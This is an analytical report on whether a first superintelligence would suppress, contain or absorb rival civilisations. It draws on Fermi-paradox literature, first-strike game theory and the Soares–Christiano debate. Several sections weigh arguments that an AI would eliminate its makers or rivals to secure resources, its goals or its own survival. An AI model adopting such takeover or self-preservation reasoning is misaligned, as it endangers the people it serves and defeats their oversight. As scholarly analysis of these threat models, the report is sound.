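# Would a First Superintelligence Suppress or Absorb Rival Civilisations?

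## The argument and where it comes from

A superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. According to one conjecture, the first superintelligence, whether a machine or a civilisation that has remade itself, would eliminate or absorb every rival it could reach. The conjecture is part of the long debate over why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations in the Galaxy. Much of its force comes from the claim that a young society reveals its position soon after it learns to build transmitters, because its broadcasts and radar escape into space. A superintelligence that wanted no rivals would then know where to find them.

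The whole argument runs in five steps, the last of which is the conclusion:

1. A superintelligent power arises somewhere before any other does.
2. It has reason to remove or absorb its competitors.
3. It can reach other stars and other galaxies.
4. Radio emissions reveal young societies to it.
5. So it finds every radio-emitting society within its range and deals with it.

Step 5 could be false even if steps 1 to 4 are all true. The power might detect a society, set out, and arrive after that society had become a match for it. The goals of its ships and colonies might also change during journeys that could take thousands of years or far longer. The conclusion therefore also requires that the power arrive before its rivals catch up and that it keep control of its ships and colonies.

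People can use the argument to forecast what a power from Earth will do, or to infer whether such a power already exists nearby. The forecast is that if no such power exists yet, our own machines or descendants will become one and suppress rivals. The inference is that no such power can be near, because humans have leaked radio for about a century and nobody has come. This inference is fragile because if any step in the argument fails, our survival could have another explanation, such as a powerful neighbour that tolerates us or one whose ships are still on their way.

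### Terms

The usual account of how a superintelligence would arise is the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that it surpasses its makers. The "first power" of a region is the earliest superintelligent civilisation or machine there that can act across interstellar distances. Suppression means destroying a rival society or preventing it from ever becoming a competitor. Absorption means taking it into the first power's own system, by force, persuasion or agreement. Both terms are broad. Absorption would include a treaty that a weaker society signed gladly, which makes the conjecture sound less grim.

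A singleton is stronger than a first power needs to be. In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, connects this to the singularity: an artificial intelligence whose abilities had grown explosively could form a singleton, and might obliterate the civilisation that built it. A singleton could also allow diverse forms of organisation within its domain. The definition doesn't specify how large that domain is. An agency might rule one planet unchallenged but have no control over the next star, and two singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect each other.

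Most versions of the argument involve self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed the concept of a machine that can build copies of itself. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) describes how an uncrewed craft controlled by an artificial intelligence would land on a planet, moon or asteroid, mine raw material, build several replicas and launch them in different directions. Each replica would then do the same at its own destination. The sender has to build only the first probe because the rest are made from local material, so a single decision by one society could in principle affect every star in the Galaxy.

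### Absence as evidence

The argument arose in the debate over the Fermi paradox, the tension between the time civilisations have had to spread and the lack of any sign of them. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, though *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) credits the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky with finding the puzzle in 1933. According to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, Fermi did not doubt that other civilisations might exist, and supposed that interstellar travel was infeasible or that travellers had never found the Earth.

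The conclusion that other civilisations do not exist came from the astronomer Michael Hart. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), he began with what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He sorted the possible explanations into four groups: space travel is infeasible, the others have chosen not to come, they have not had time, or they came and did not stay. He rejected all four and concluded that we are very likely the only intelligent beings in the Galaxy.

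Later writers relied on his reply to the second group. Suppose that the inhabitants of a planet of Vega preferred spiritual contemplation to exploration in 600,000 BC. That would explain why they stayed at home in that year, but not why they were still there a thousand years later, or why nobody came from Procyon or Altair. An explanation from choice has to hold for every species at every stage of its history. On timing, Hart argued that it would take an unlikely coincidence for others to be on their way but not yet here. By his estimate a spacefaring species could cross the Galaxy in under two million years, and the Galaxy is about ten billion years old. The first spacefaring species would therefore have taken some 5,000 of those two-million-year intervals to appear, and ours would have followed within one.

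Hart's case thus depends on the point that one expanding civilisation is enough, whatever all the others do, and every later version of the argument uses the same logic. Bostrom makes the point by saying that it takes only one match to start a fire. Hart expected cultures descended from ours to occupy most of the habitable planets in the Galaxy, and in a full Galaxy new civilisations would have nowhere to arise. Step 3 and a mild form of the forecast follow from this without any civilisation attacking another, and Hart did not claim that one would.

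In *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1981), Frank Tipler made self-reproducing machines the colonisers, a case he had set out at greater length in journal papers from 1980 on. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) points out that Hart had mentioned robots in just one sentence, as possible crew for ships carrying frozen embryos. Tipler also drew a wider conclusion than Hart, that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe, not just the Galaxy. His probes were explorers and messengers. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*, he recommended them over radio for making contact, partly because the sender need not guess which frequency the other species uses. He assumed a machine of roughly human ability, not a superintelligence, so if he was right, step 3 requires much less capability than step 1 provides.

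Readers objected to Tipler's argument in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of letters published in Physics Today in March 1982. The radio astronomer Frank Drake thought its weakness was Tipler's "readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". A society rich enough to launch such probes could use the same resources to improve life at home, and Drake doubted that any would spend them on a result 100,000 years away. Hart's point that one exception is enough partly answers this, since among thousands of societies one might well be unusual enough to launch the probes. That answer is weaker if there are few societies, and weaker still for the suppression argument, which needs a society that both launches the probes and intends harm by them.

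The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford raised a different worry in the same pages, that the machines would mutate much as living things do, because copying is never perfect and cosmic rays would alter them further. They could compete for the raw materials of other systems, or return deranged and destroy the biosphere of the world that built them. Benford argued that a society able to plan over a thousand years would foresee this and keep its machines within perhaps a few hundred parsecs of home (roughly a thousand light years). He imagined thousands of such "spheres of self-interest" in the Galaxy, with little overlap. If he is right, the more far-sighted a first power is, the less willing it will be to send out the machines that step 3 relies on.

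### Deadly probes

Machines that destroy life were by then familiar from fiction. Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which he began to publish in 1963, describe self-replicating war machines that roam the Galaxy and kill all life they find. The stories gave their name to the berserker hypothesis, the idea that lethal probes have already destroyed the civilisations that astronomers might otherwise have found. No single person is known to have first proposed it as a serious answer to Fermi's question. It seems to have formed gradually as a reply to Hart and Tipler, because if probes can kill, the Galaxy could be silent even if other civilisations once lived in it.

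David Brin, an astronomer who also writes science fiction, brought the scenario into the scientific literature in *The Great Silence* (1983). He accepted that spacefaring species or their machines ought to pervade the Galaxy and catalogued the factors that might explain why they apparently do not. Most explanations require life, intelligence or long survival to be rare, which lowers a term in the Drake equation, the product of factors that estimates how many technological civilisations exist at a given time. Deadly probes could explain the silence without any of these being rare. A lecturer's summary of the paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, supposes that one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic and sends out killing machines. Life can then be common and the desire to travel universal, and the sky will still be quiet, because every other species dies shortly after it discovers radio.

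The summary also covers friendly probes, which would seek out young species and help them. Such probes would make the puzzle worse, because civilisations that received help would last longer and there ought to be more of them to notice.

In his popular essay *Xenology*, Brin distinguishes two versions of the deadly probe. In Saberhagen's, a civilisation releases the machines by accident. In a variant Brin credits to Benford, a particularly paranoid species wants to prevent any potential competitor from arising, so it fills the Galaxy with probes that wait for new radio traffic and then bomb its source. Only the second version contains step 2, because an accidental release needs no motive. It is also the nearest thing in this literature to the full argument, since it includes a first arrival that wants no rivals, self-replicating machines and radio as the trigger. However, it does not include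 superintelligence, since the senders may be no cleverer than we are and the probes follow instructions written long before.

The essay describes a third route to suppression, which involves no weapons. Simply by using a living planet, settlers will probably prevent any native species from developing intelligence there, unless they set aside large reserves. A power could suppress thousands of future civilisations this way without ever knowing they had been possible.

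The deadly-probe scenario fits what astronomers observe, but that is weak support, because any explanation that eliminates the civilisations they might otherwise detect would fit easily. Brin offers no evidence that such probes exist, and he says in the essay that every hypothesis on his list has its problems. In a passage of the 1983 paper that Science Frontiers reprints, he also suggests a kinder reason for the silence: older species might be keeping quiet, as adults do in a nursery, so as not to disturb a sleeping child.

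### The superintelligent version

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2008), in *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?*, argued that information technology grows exponentially, so a civilisation needs only about 250 years to go from sending messages on horseback to filling its solar system with intelligent processes. By his figures, the computing power of the world's machines rose from a hundredth of a calculation per second to 10<sup>17</sup> over the twentieth century, and will reach about 10<sup>69</sup> by the end of the twenty-first. An increase of fifty-two orders of magnitude in one century, after nineteen in the previous one, is very hard to believe, but his argument does not depend on it. If some civilisations are millions of years ahead of us, as he thought most estimates implied, a delay of ten thousand years in their singularity makes no difference.

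Kurzweil thought such a civilisation would be impossible to miss. People often compare searching for alien signals to looking for a needle in a haystack, but he answered that one advanced civilisation would produce trillions of trillions of needles, even if it had given up radio as its main means of communication. Any particular civilisation might have destroyed itself or chosen silence, but he found it incredible that all of them had, which is the same reasoning Hart used. He concluded that the others do not exist and that we are in the lead. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he speculated that our intelligence could saturate the universe within 300 years if the speed of light turned out not to be a limit, and stressed that this condition was a conjecture.

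Kurzweil therefore supports steps 1 and 3 and, like Hart, does not address step 2. His view is also hard to reconcile with Brin's scenario. Deadly probes explain a quiet sky only if they are quiet too, whereas a superintelligence of Kurzweil's kind would be the most conspicuous thing in the Galaxy.

The claim that the first superintelligence would shut out the rest appears most bluntly in online discussion. One forum contributor argued that being first in one's galaxy is unremarkable because, if intelligent agents typically conquer their galaxy quickly and so suppress the evolution of later species, most intelligent species that ever evolve will be the first in theirs. Another replied that "galaxy" should be replaced with "past light cone", the region from which light has had time to arrive, since conquerors travelling at nearly the speed of light would give almost no warning. Both arguments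 assume conquest, which neither contributor defended at any length.

Radio plays no part in that version. A power that occupies every system doesn't need to listen for newcomers, because it is there before they can evolve. Step 4 is relevant only if the power leaves most planets alone and reacts to what it hears. Hart and Tipler describe occupation, while Benford describes a paranoid species that reacts, so the full argument combines two mechanisms from different authors. No single author seems to have asserted all five steps in a founding text, and support for one step does not carry over to the next.

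Step 1 remains a supposition from here on, since the question is what a first power would do if there were one. The report begins with step 2, under two headings. The first covers the reasons to remove rivals, including the physicist Alexander Berezin's "first in, last out" argument, and the second covers the reasons to absorb, bargain with or protect them. The report then tests step 3 in the section on how far and how fast a power could spread, and step 4 in the section on how far away a listener could detect a radio-emitting society. Step 5 needs the two extra claims about timing and control, so one section covers how a power gets from hearing a society to reaching it, and another covers whether a single power could keep control of a galaxy. The backward inference from our own survival and the quiet sky comes after these sections because it depends on every earlier step.

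## Why a first power might remove its rivals

Writers who expect a first power to remove its rivals propose four motives. It might fear what the rivals will become, want the matter and energy they live on, have aims they would obstruct, or wish to stop anyone from releasing machines that multiply without limit. The motive affects who is in danger, since a power that wants resources will take a planet whether or not it emits signals.

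### Security

The security motive for removing a rival concerns what it might build next, since a society that has just learned to build transmitters cannot hurt a power that crosses interstellar space. If civilisations advance nearly as quickly as Kurzweil supposed, a rival is detectable but harmless for only a short time, and a power that waits may later face an equal. The easiest time to stop a competitor would then be just after it reveals itself.

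Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, makes a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?* Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if the humans themselves could not. Soares thinks the existing machine would find it easier to take the humans apart than to watch people clever enough to evade it, or to build everything so robustly that a second superintelligence could do no damage. An alien radio society differs because it has not yet built its first superintelligence, and it may be many light years from the power, which makes it harder to watch.

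One contributor to an online discussion of the Fermi paradox went further and concluded that suppressing competitors must be among the highest priorities of the most powerful agents. On this argument, surviving civilisations are those that guard against threats to their existence, and the largest threat is other civilisations, which might attack or accidentally release self-replicating machines. The earliest civilisations could have protected themselves only by preventing all others from developing, and they would have left no traces, because traces would alert any competitor they had missed. They would therefore scatter small automatic devices through the Galaxy to sterilise planets rather than colonise it.

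Survival is weak evidence of suppression. An old civilisation may have survived because it was distant or well defended, or because nobody ever attacked it. The devices would also be dangerous. The contributor conceded that a society which captured one and removed its limits on copying would have a terrible weapon, and supposed that some devices must already have destroyed themselves after tampering. A power that spread them around the Galaxy for its own safety would be putting the technology it fears most within reach of its potential rivals. Another participant replied that this was the classic berserker scenario and not very plausible.

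### Resources

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that the first life to reach interstellar travel eradicates all competition to fuel its own expansion, most likely without noticing. It need not fear or hate its rivals, just as a construction crew demolishes an anthill simply because it has no incentive to protect it. Even if the civilisation's members tried to be careful, he adds, their self-replicating probes would probably still destroy other life.

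Berezin reaches this conclusion from a broad definition of life, which could include biological organisms, machines that rebelled against their makers or minds the size of planets, as long as they grow and reproduce. He excludes any civilisation that never reaches space travel or interstellar communication because, he argues, nobody could detect it and it must have stopped growing. This is a fair way to decide which civilisations astronomers might see, but a poor way to predict what a first power will do, because it makes growth part of the definition and so leaves out any power that could expand and chooses not to.

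Berezin compares the situation to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each of them gains by taking more. He argues that one bad actor is enough, since a single rogue AI could fill a whole supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself. He sees no use in asking why it would do that, because he thinks only its ability to do so matters. Drake had already criticised Tipler for making the same leap from possible to inevitable.

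The bad-actor argument also has a problem, because Hart's point that one exception is enough applies to many civilisations, while the conjecture is only about the first power. That some civilisation would probably wreck the commons doesn't show that the first one would, and a less greedy first power could restrain greedy ones that came later.

Soares argues that an indifferent machine would take the energy stored in a planet's living things whenever that energy exceeded what collecting it required. He recalls, though he says he has not checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. The machine could also take the Sun, and if it enclosed or dismantled it, life on Earth would freeze whether or not the machine wanted its atoms. A small gain in speed might let the machine's probes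 reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied beneath the essay that the quantities matter. He guessed that killing humans would increase a machine's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought that keeping the Earth habitable would also slow the machine's development, probably by closer to a month than a year, but that the machine would lose very little from this delay in the end. His view is plausible for sunlight, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and a machine could let that light through while taking nearly all the rest. Sparing one planet would be an even smaller loss for a power that already has other stars.

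The resource motive is therefore real but weak. A construction crew that cared a little about ants might still destroy an anthill because moving the building would be too expensive. A power in the position Christiano describes could spare its rivals while giving up almost nothing, so it would destroy them for their resources only if it did not care about them at all.

### Goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final aims will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because these help with almost anything. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to cover planets with gardens both need energy and need to stay in existence. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, applies the thesis to extraterrestrial civilisations. He argues that, whatever their ultimate goals, they would seek self-preservation and resources, as other intelligent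 agents do. If he is right, we could predict some of what an alien civilisation wants, even though nobody has direct evidence of it.

The forum post *How singleton contradicts longtermism* predicts that the first agent to reach superintelligence will become a singleton and will regard any independent agent with different values as a risk to its goals. According to the post, the most effective way to manage a risk is to eliminate it, so the singleton would try to prevent any agent it could not fully control from emerging. Even a well-meaning singleton could do terrible things to other agents to avoid something it considered worse.

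The argument also applies to peaceful rivals. Suppose a young society will never attack anyone but will one day settle other systems. If it fills a system with gardens, the first power can't use that system to prove theorems. A first power with plans for the whole Galaxy therefore loses resources to the society, and loses more if the society starts expanding early. This argument is stronger than the one about the biosphere's energy, because removing the society would secure everything it might later occupy as well as its home planet.

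Instrumental convergence can explain why a first power would have some reason to remove its rivals, but not how much it would give up to do so, which makes it too weak a basis for predicting that they would be removed. A power that wants only to keep one planetary system in good order has little use for a thousand more, and a power that values a variety of living societies would defeat its own purpose by removing them. Even a power that sees its rivals as a risk may do better to guard against them than to eliminate them.

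### Order

The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman gave a more public-spirited motive in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), a reply to Tipler. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they argued that if the descendants of a single self-replicating probe multiplied exponentially, they could convert the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of the probe within two million years. Sagan and Newman concluded that any species intelligent enough to build such a probe would recognise the danger. Like Benford, they feared mutation, which according to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) might also lead the probes to overcome every reasonable limit on their reproduction.

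This is an argument for restraint rather than suppression, but Berezin attributes a further step to Sagan and Newman, that an intelligent race would also try to destroy any other life that did not restrict itself in the same way. Other accounts of their paper are milder. According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), they suggested that some civilisations had built machines to prey on self-replicating probes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) mentions only their warning of a dangerous infection of the Galaxy and their view that advanced civilisations may avoid such systems. Of these accounts, only Berezin's paraphrase makes life itself the target, which goes much further than hunting rogue machines.

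Even so, the motive can lead to suppression, because rogue probes would be hard to deal with once released. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) considers mutant probes that prey on normal ones. The predators would struggle to catch the normal probes, which are always spreading outward at top speed, because they can go no faster themselves. *CONTEXT: Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who cited a study in which large numbers of prey probes persisted throughout the Galaxy despite the predators. If police machines face the same difficulty, a power that wants order has to act before the probes are launched, and its obvious targets are young technological societies.

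Tipler argued that engineers, unlike biological evolution, have foresight and could build in restrictions so deep that a mutated probe would never function. A checksum, a number calculated from a file to reveal copying errors, might be enough. Sagan and Newman did not think such safeguards could be relied on across a galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* takes a middle position: a strategic AI would still replicate, but slowly and under audit, because it would regard uncontrolled replication as a major risk.

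A power that cared only about order would have no reason to oppose societies that built safe machines or none. It would need to control what they launched, and removing the societies is just one way to do that.

### When it pays to strike first

Fear can cause a war between two powers that both prefer peace. Suppose A and B can each destroy the other, neither can know the other's intentions, and each must decide whether to strike or wait before knowing the other's choice. The values in the table are illustrative, and each pair lists A's value first.

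| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
| **A strikes** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. Striking a rival that was waiting is nearly as good, less the cost of the attack. An exchange of strikes leaves each side with something, and a power that waits while the other strikes loses everything. Let *q* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will strike. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − *q*) to A, and striking is worth 9(1 − *q*) + 3*q*, so A does better to strike whenever *q* is greater than one quarter. More generally, write P for the value of peace, W for striking a rival that waits, M for an exchange of strikes and L for waiting while the rival strikes. As long as P exceeds W and M exceeds L, striking first is the best reply when

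*q* > (P − W) / ((P − W) + (M − L)).

If W is greater than P, A should strike no matter what it expects B to do. The resource and goals motives can make W greater than P, because they make the rival's disappearance a gain in itself. If striking first doesn't reduce the damage B can inflict, M equals L and fear gives A no reason to strike. Nuclear states have relied on this by keeping weapons that would survive an attack, and an interstellar power with ships in many systems might have the same protection.

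Mutual fear can push *q* over the threshold even if most powers prefer peace. Suppose everyone knows that 10 per cent of powers attack regardless. If there were no other attackers, A would wait, because 10 per cent is below its threshold of one quarter. But suppose another 20 per cent prefer peace but will strike if they see more than a 5 per cent chance of attack. They see a 10 per cent chance, so they strike. The remaining 70 per cent, which are like A, then face a 30 per cent chance of attack and strike too, so every power attacks even though 90 per cent preferred peace.

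This is called the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, or Schelling's dilemma, after the economist Thomas Schelling. *Place Your Bets* (Koberlein, 2023) explains it with two strangers who meet while lost in the woods. They would do best to look for the way out together, but each may knock the other unconscious for fear of being attacked first.

Several writers have applied this kind of reasoning to other civilisations. *Hunters in the dark*, a poster by Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) for the Royal Astronomical Society's National Astronomy Meeting, applied game theory to Brin's deadly probes. In 2018, as Dam (2026) reports in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis applied a two-player game of the Cold War to first contact. War is the risk-dominant equilibrium of their game, which roughly means that it is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what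 the other will do. They feared that the lack of communication could lead both sides into war.

Steven Firth objects that the trap depends on both sides putting safety ahead of reward. By Koberlein's account, Firth thinks we would know a good deal about any aliens we met. They would have evolved in the same physical universe and developed technology, which takes cooperation, and if they could travel between stars they would probably have overcome serious social and environmental problems. Each side could therefore expect large benefits from contact and expect the other to see them too. In the table's terms, this raises P and lowers *q*, which is a legitimate way to escape the trap. However, his evidence is about cooperation within a society, which need not extend to outsiders. Europeans cooperated with each other while colonising the Americas. A machine that had displaced its makers would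 give even less reason to expect cooperation.

### Third parties

The table has only two players, and so do many published arguments. Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision, and ten assume a known set of players. In Dam's model, a civilisation that has located another can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, but can never be sure it has found all its neighbours. An unseen third party might punish a strike, help a civilisation that held back, or destroy the located neighbour anyway.

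Dam asks how probable such intervention can be before the choice that looks best without third parties loses its advantage under some belief about them. Let *m* be that advantage, in expected periods of survival, *a* the chance of getting through a period in which nobody attacks, and *n* the number of periods after the first. The choice remains better, whatever else the civilisation believes, as long as the probability that an unseen party acts is at most

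*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

In Dam's worked example, the neighbour is a known aggressor that attacks in every later period, and each attack has a 99 per cent chance of success. The civilisation's own strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time, and *a* is 0.9. With two later periods, the civilisation can expect to survive 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so *m* is 0.722 and the threshold is about 0.445. The threshold falls to 0.398 with six later periods and to 0.039 with two hundred. So if the civilisation plans far ahead, a small chance of outside intervention is enough to outweigh the benefit of striking even a known aggressor.

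Dam proves only that, above the threshold, some belief about the unseen parties favours a different choice. That belief could be far-fetched. The same reasoning undermines the case for doing nothing, whose threshold also tends to zero. The result matters because a first power can't be certain that it is the first. If it hopes to live for a very long time, it needs either great confidence that no unseen party will respond or a definite view of how one would.

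Jebari and Asker drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same uncertainty in 2024. They argued that a civilisation that finds one neighbour close by should suspect that many more exist undetected, and that something keeps them from attacking each other. If both sides reason this way, they avoid the trap.

### The dark forest

The best-known version of the first-strike argument comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters, each of whom keeps silent and shoots anyone who gives away their position. Liu's characters take as axioms that survival is every civilisation's primary need and that civilisations keep expanding while the total amount of matter stays the same. They add a "chain of suspicion", in which neither side can be sure of the other's intentions or of what the other believes about its own, and a "technological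 explosion", in which a backward civilisation may suddenly leap ahead.

*Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction, shows that the two axioms are not enough to produce the dark forest, so it adds further conditions from the novel before analysing when silence and pre-emption are equilibria. For example, civilisations that could read each other's intentions, or defend themselves easily, might satisfy both axioms and still leave their neighbours alone.

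Liu's dark forest argument also fits a first power poorly. His hunters hide because any of them might meet a better shot, but a power that knew it had no equal would not need to hide. His point about technological explosions still applies, since one can turn a harmless neighbour into a possible danger. Yet a superintelligence has already been through such an explosion. If technology has a ceiling, a newcomer can at best catch up technologically, and it would have one planetary system against many. If there is no ceiling, the first power can keep advancing too. Either way the danger is smaller, though the newcomer might still become capable of serious damage without overtaking the first power.

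The physicist Adrian Kent proposed something similar before the novel appeared, in a 2005 paper that *Science* rejected. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent 2011) suggests that life is common and that natural selection across the Galaxy tends to eliminate species that advertise themselves. Inhabited planets are far apart and hard to find, so predators reach the ones whose inhabitants make themselves conspicuous. Species don't have to decide to hide, and some may survive because they lack the intelligence or the interest to broadcast.

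Kent adds a reason for removing a neighbour that poses no threat and has nothing worth taking. A noisy society may draw predators to the region, so even a species that prefers to stay hidden might silence it. This is close to a motive for attacking a society simply because it uses radio. But it assumes that a stronger predator exists elsewhere, and a power at the top of the hierarchy would have no such predator to fear.

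Kent acknowledges that a predator that silences a conspicuous planet gives observers elsewhere a clue that someone has taken it over. The predator could make the takeover look like self-destruction, but observers would grow suspicious if several neighbouring species seemed to destroy themselves in quick succession. Fear of being noticed might deter every would-be predator, in which case the noisy species would survive. Kent therefore suggests a mixed population in which some species hunt, some watch the hunters and some keep still. He also allows for a single dominant predator that stays as stealthy as possible, which is the closest his paper comes to describing a first power.

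Hanson complained in *On Berserkers* that Kent's account was a collection of strategic fragments. Kent had declined to build a model because too many quantities were unknown, and Hanson replied that even an inaccurate model could show whether any such arrangement was self-consistent. That criticism seems right, since Kent's discussion shows how easily the threat of predation can cancel itself out. Hanson also thought that Kent overestimated the value of inhabited planets. In Hanson's view, they might be slightly more valuable than empty ones, but their inhabitants would matter mainly as potential competitors for everything else, which is again the goals motive.

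The hypothesis has another weakness as an explanation of the silence. Kent claims only that selection has "very significantly suppressed" conspicuous life, but Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that such a mechanism must be extremely reliable, because removing even 99 per cent of other civilisations would do little to resolve the paradox.

### A society that is not yet a threat

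The first-strike game assumes that the players are near-equals, but a young society whose broadcasts reach a superintelligence cannot attack it. With *q* at zero, striking beats waiting only if the power would be better off without the society even in peacetime. If the power strikes out of fear, it must therefore fear what the society could do later. Let *r* be the chance that the society becomes dangerous before the power can stop it, H the harm it would then do, and C the total loss from striking now. If the only alternative is to leave the society alone, safety favours a strike when C is less than *r* × H.

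At first sight this favours suppression. *H* could be everything the power has, so even a tiny *r* might justify an attack that required almost no resources. Kent suspected that conquest could be that easy. When others doubted that an advanced species would bother to conquer the Earth, he replied that three bored alien undergraduates might do it as a holiday project with borrowed laboratory equipment. He also observed that great empires have taken an interest in small and unpromising territories, often because their technology made conquest easy.

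But the superiority that makes C small also makes *r* small. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He was thinking of a machine on the same planet as the humans. News from another star arrives years late, so a distant power would need guards close to the society, and without them *r* could be much higher. C also includes more than the weapon, because an attack might expose the attacker or provoke someone unseen, and it would destroy anything the society could have offered if it had survived.

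If a power could protect or destroy a young society with almost no effort, concerns about safety and resources would not determine which it did. Christiano concluded that even tiny preferences for or against the weaker society's survival would outweigh those concerns. Greater intelligence does not by itself produce such preferences. Soares believes that making a machine care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. But he thinks it moderately likely that a machine would care a little about something resembling humans, though it might then replace humans with a version it liked better.

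Christiano put the chance that a takeover by AI would kill billions of people closer to 50 per cent than to 99. He considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die. A machine at war with an equal might take bystanders' resources to gain a few days that could decide the war. Soares did not expect long struggles, and suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how easily a single machine could gain a decisive advantage. If Soares is right, the cause of death that Christiano thought most likely would mostly be absent. The conjecture is that a power with no equal would suppress its rivals, but such a power has less need to do so than one still fighting for its position.

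## Why it might absorb, bargain with or protect them instead

A power that could destroy a young society with almost no effort could also protect it, recruit it or leave it alone with almost no effort. An argument that compares destruction only with doing nothing therefore leaves out protection and recruitment.

### Five fates short of destruction

Under forced absorption, the power takes over the society's planet and institutions, and the inhabitants live on its terms. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, imagine a stronger civilisation that incorporates ours to sell us its products, keep us as pets or have us mine raw materials. They think this could leave us better or worse off, depending on its methods. They also quote a suggestion by Carl Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii that a stronger species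 might keep us for some rare talent we don't know we have, much as people keep sea lions partly because they can balance a ball on their noses.

In a voluntary merger, the society agrees to join, and its aims influence what the combined system does afterwards. The line between this and forced absorption isn't sharp, because a society that must join or die has little choice, and a superintelligence might be able to persuade a weaker society of almost anything.

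Under containment, the power lets the society keep its planet and run its internal affairs, but stops it from building anything dangerous or settling other systems. It would place probes, called monitors, in or near the planetary system in advance to watch it and, if ordered, to act. Permanent containment counts as suppression because the society never becomes a competitor, but it doesn't require killing anyone.

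Non-interference and indifference both leave the society alone, and the inhabitants might not be able to tell them apart. But if a construction project threatened their planet, a power with a policy of non-interference would move the project, while an indifferent one would not. Baum and colleagues compare an indifferent visitor to a scuba diver who photographs a sea anemone, which takes no notice of the diver.

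A society may not know that another power owns its planet. In *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, the physicist Gato-Rivera (2005) proposed that advanced civilisations already occupy all typical galaxies, or large parts of them, and that ours is a primitive "subcivilisation" inside the territory of one of them. We would not count as its citizens. Owners with low ethical standards would abuse us, and we would be painfully aware of our position, whereas owners with high standards would treat us as a protected species and most of us would never learn that they existed. She allows that some UFOs could be the owners' craft, and takes the lack of any recorded attack as a possible clue that the owners have high standards. The clue is very weak, because there would be no attacks in an empty galaxy either. The whole proposal is also highly speculative.

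### Ignoring, containing or eliminating

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice between these policies depends on. Let the first power's whole domain be worth 1, and let *v* be the value the power places on the young society, for whatever reason.

| Policy | Cost of carrying it out | Chance of losing everything | Value destroyed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
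| Contain | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 | 0 | 0.00000011 |
| Eliminate | 0.000000001 | 0 | *v* | 0.000000001 + *v* |

If *v* is zero, the power loses 100,000 times as much by ignoring the society as by eliminating it. Eliminating the society remains better than ignoring it until *v* reaches almost one ten-thousandth of everything the power has. Containment removes nearly all the danger and leaves the society alive, so elimination is better than containment only if *v* is below 0.000000109, or about one part in nine million.

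One part in nine million is a higher bar than it seems. In a galaxy of 100 billion equally valuable planetary systems, it amounts to about 11,000 systems, and a power could care about a society and still value it less than that. Most of this figure comes from the risk that containment will fail, so better guards lower the bar. If they were ten times as reliable, the society would need to be worth about 1,900 systems. Christiano's figure for a machine that guards humans on its own planet is one in a billion. If the remaining risk were that low, a value of about a hundred systems would be enough, even if elimination were free.

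The table also makes two simplifications that favour opposite policies. First, it counts the risk of containment only once, but a power that means to last must take that risk repeatedly. If the chance of failure were one in ten million every thousand years, the chance of at least one failure in a billion years would be about 9.5 per cent. A society that has been eliminated needs no guarding, although a sterile planet might if life could start there again. Second, the table assumes that elimination is perfectly safe. If an attack had even a one-in-a-million chance of provoking an unseen power that could destroy the attacker, containment would be the better choice even with *v* at zero.

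The dispute is therefore about whether the power values other minds at all and how reliable containment is. Most proposals for a tolerant first power are attempts to show that *v* is above zero, either because the society has value in itself or because it, or somebody else, can offer something in return for its survival.

### Merging goals instead of fighting

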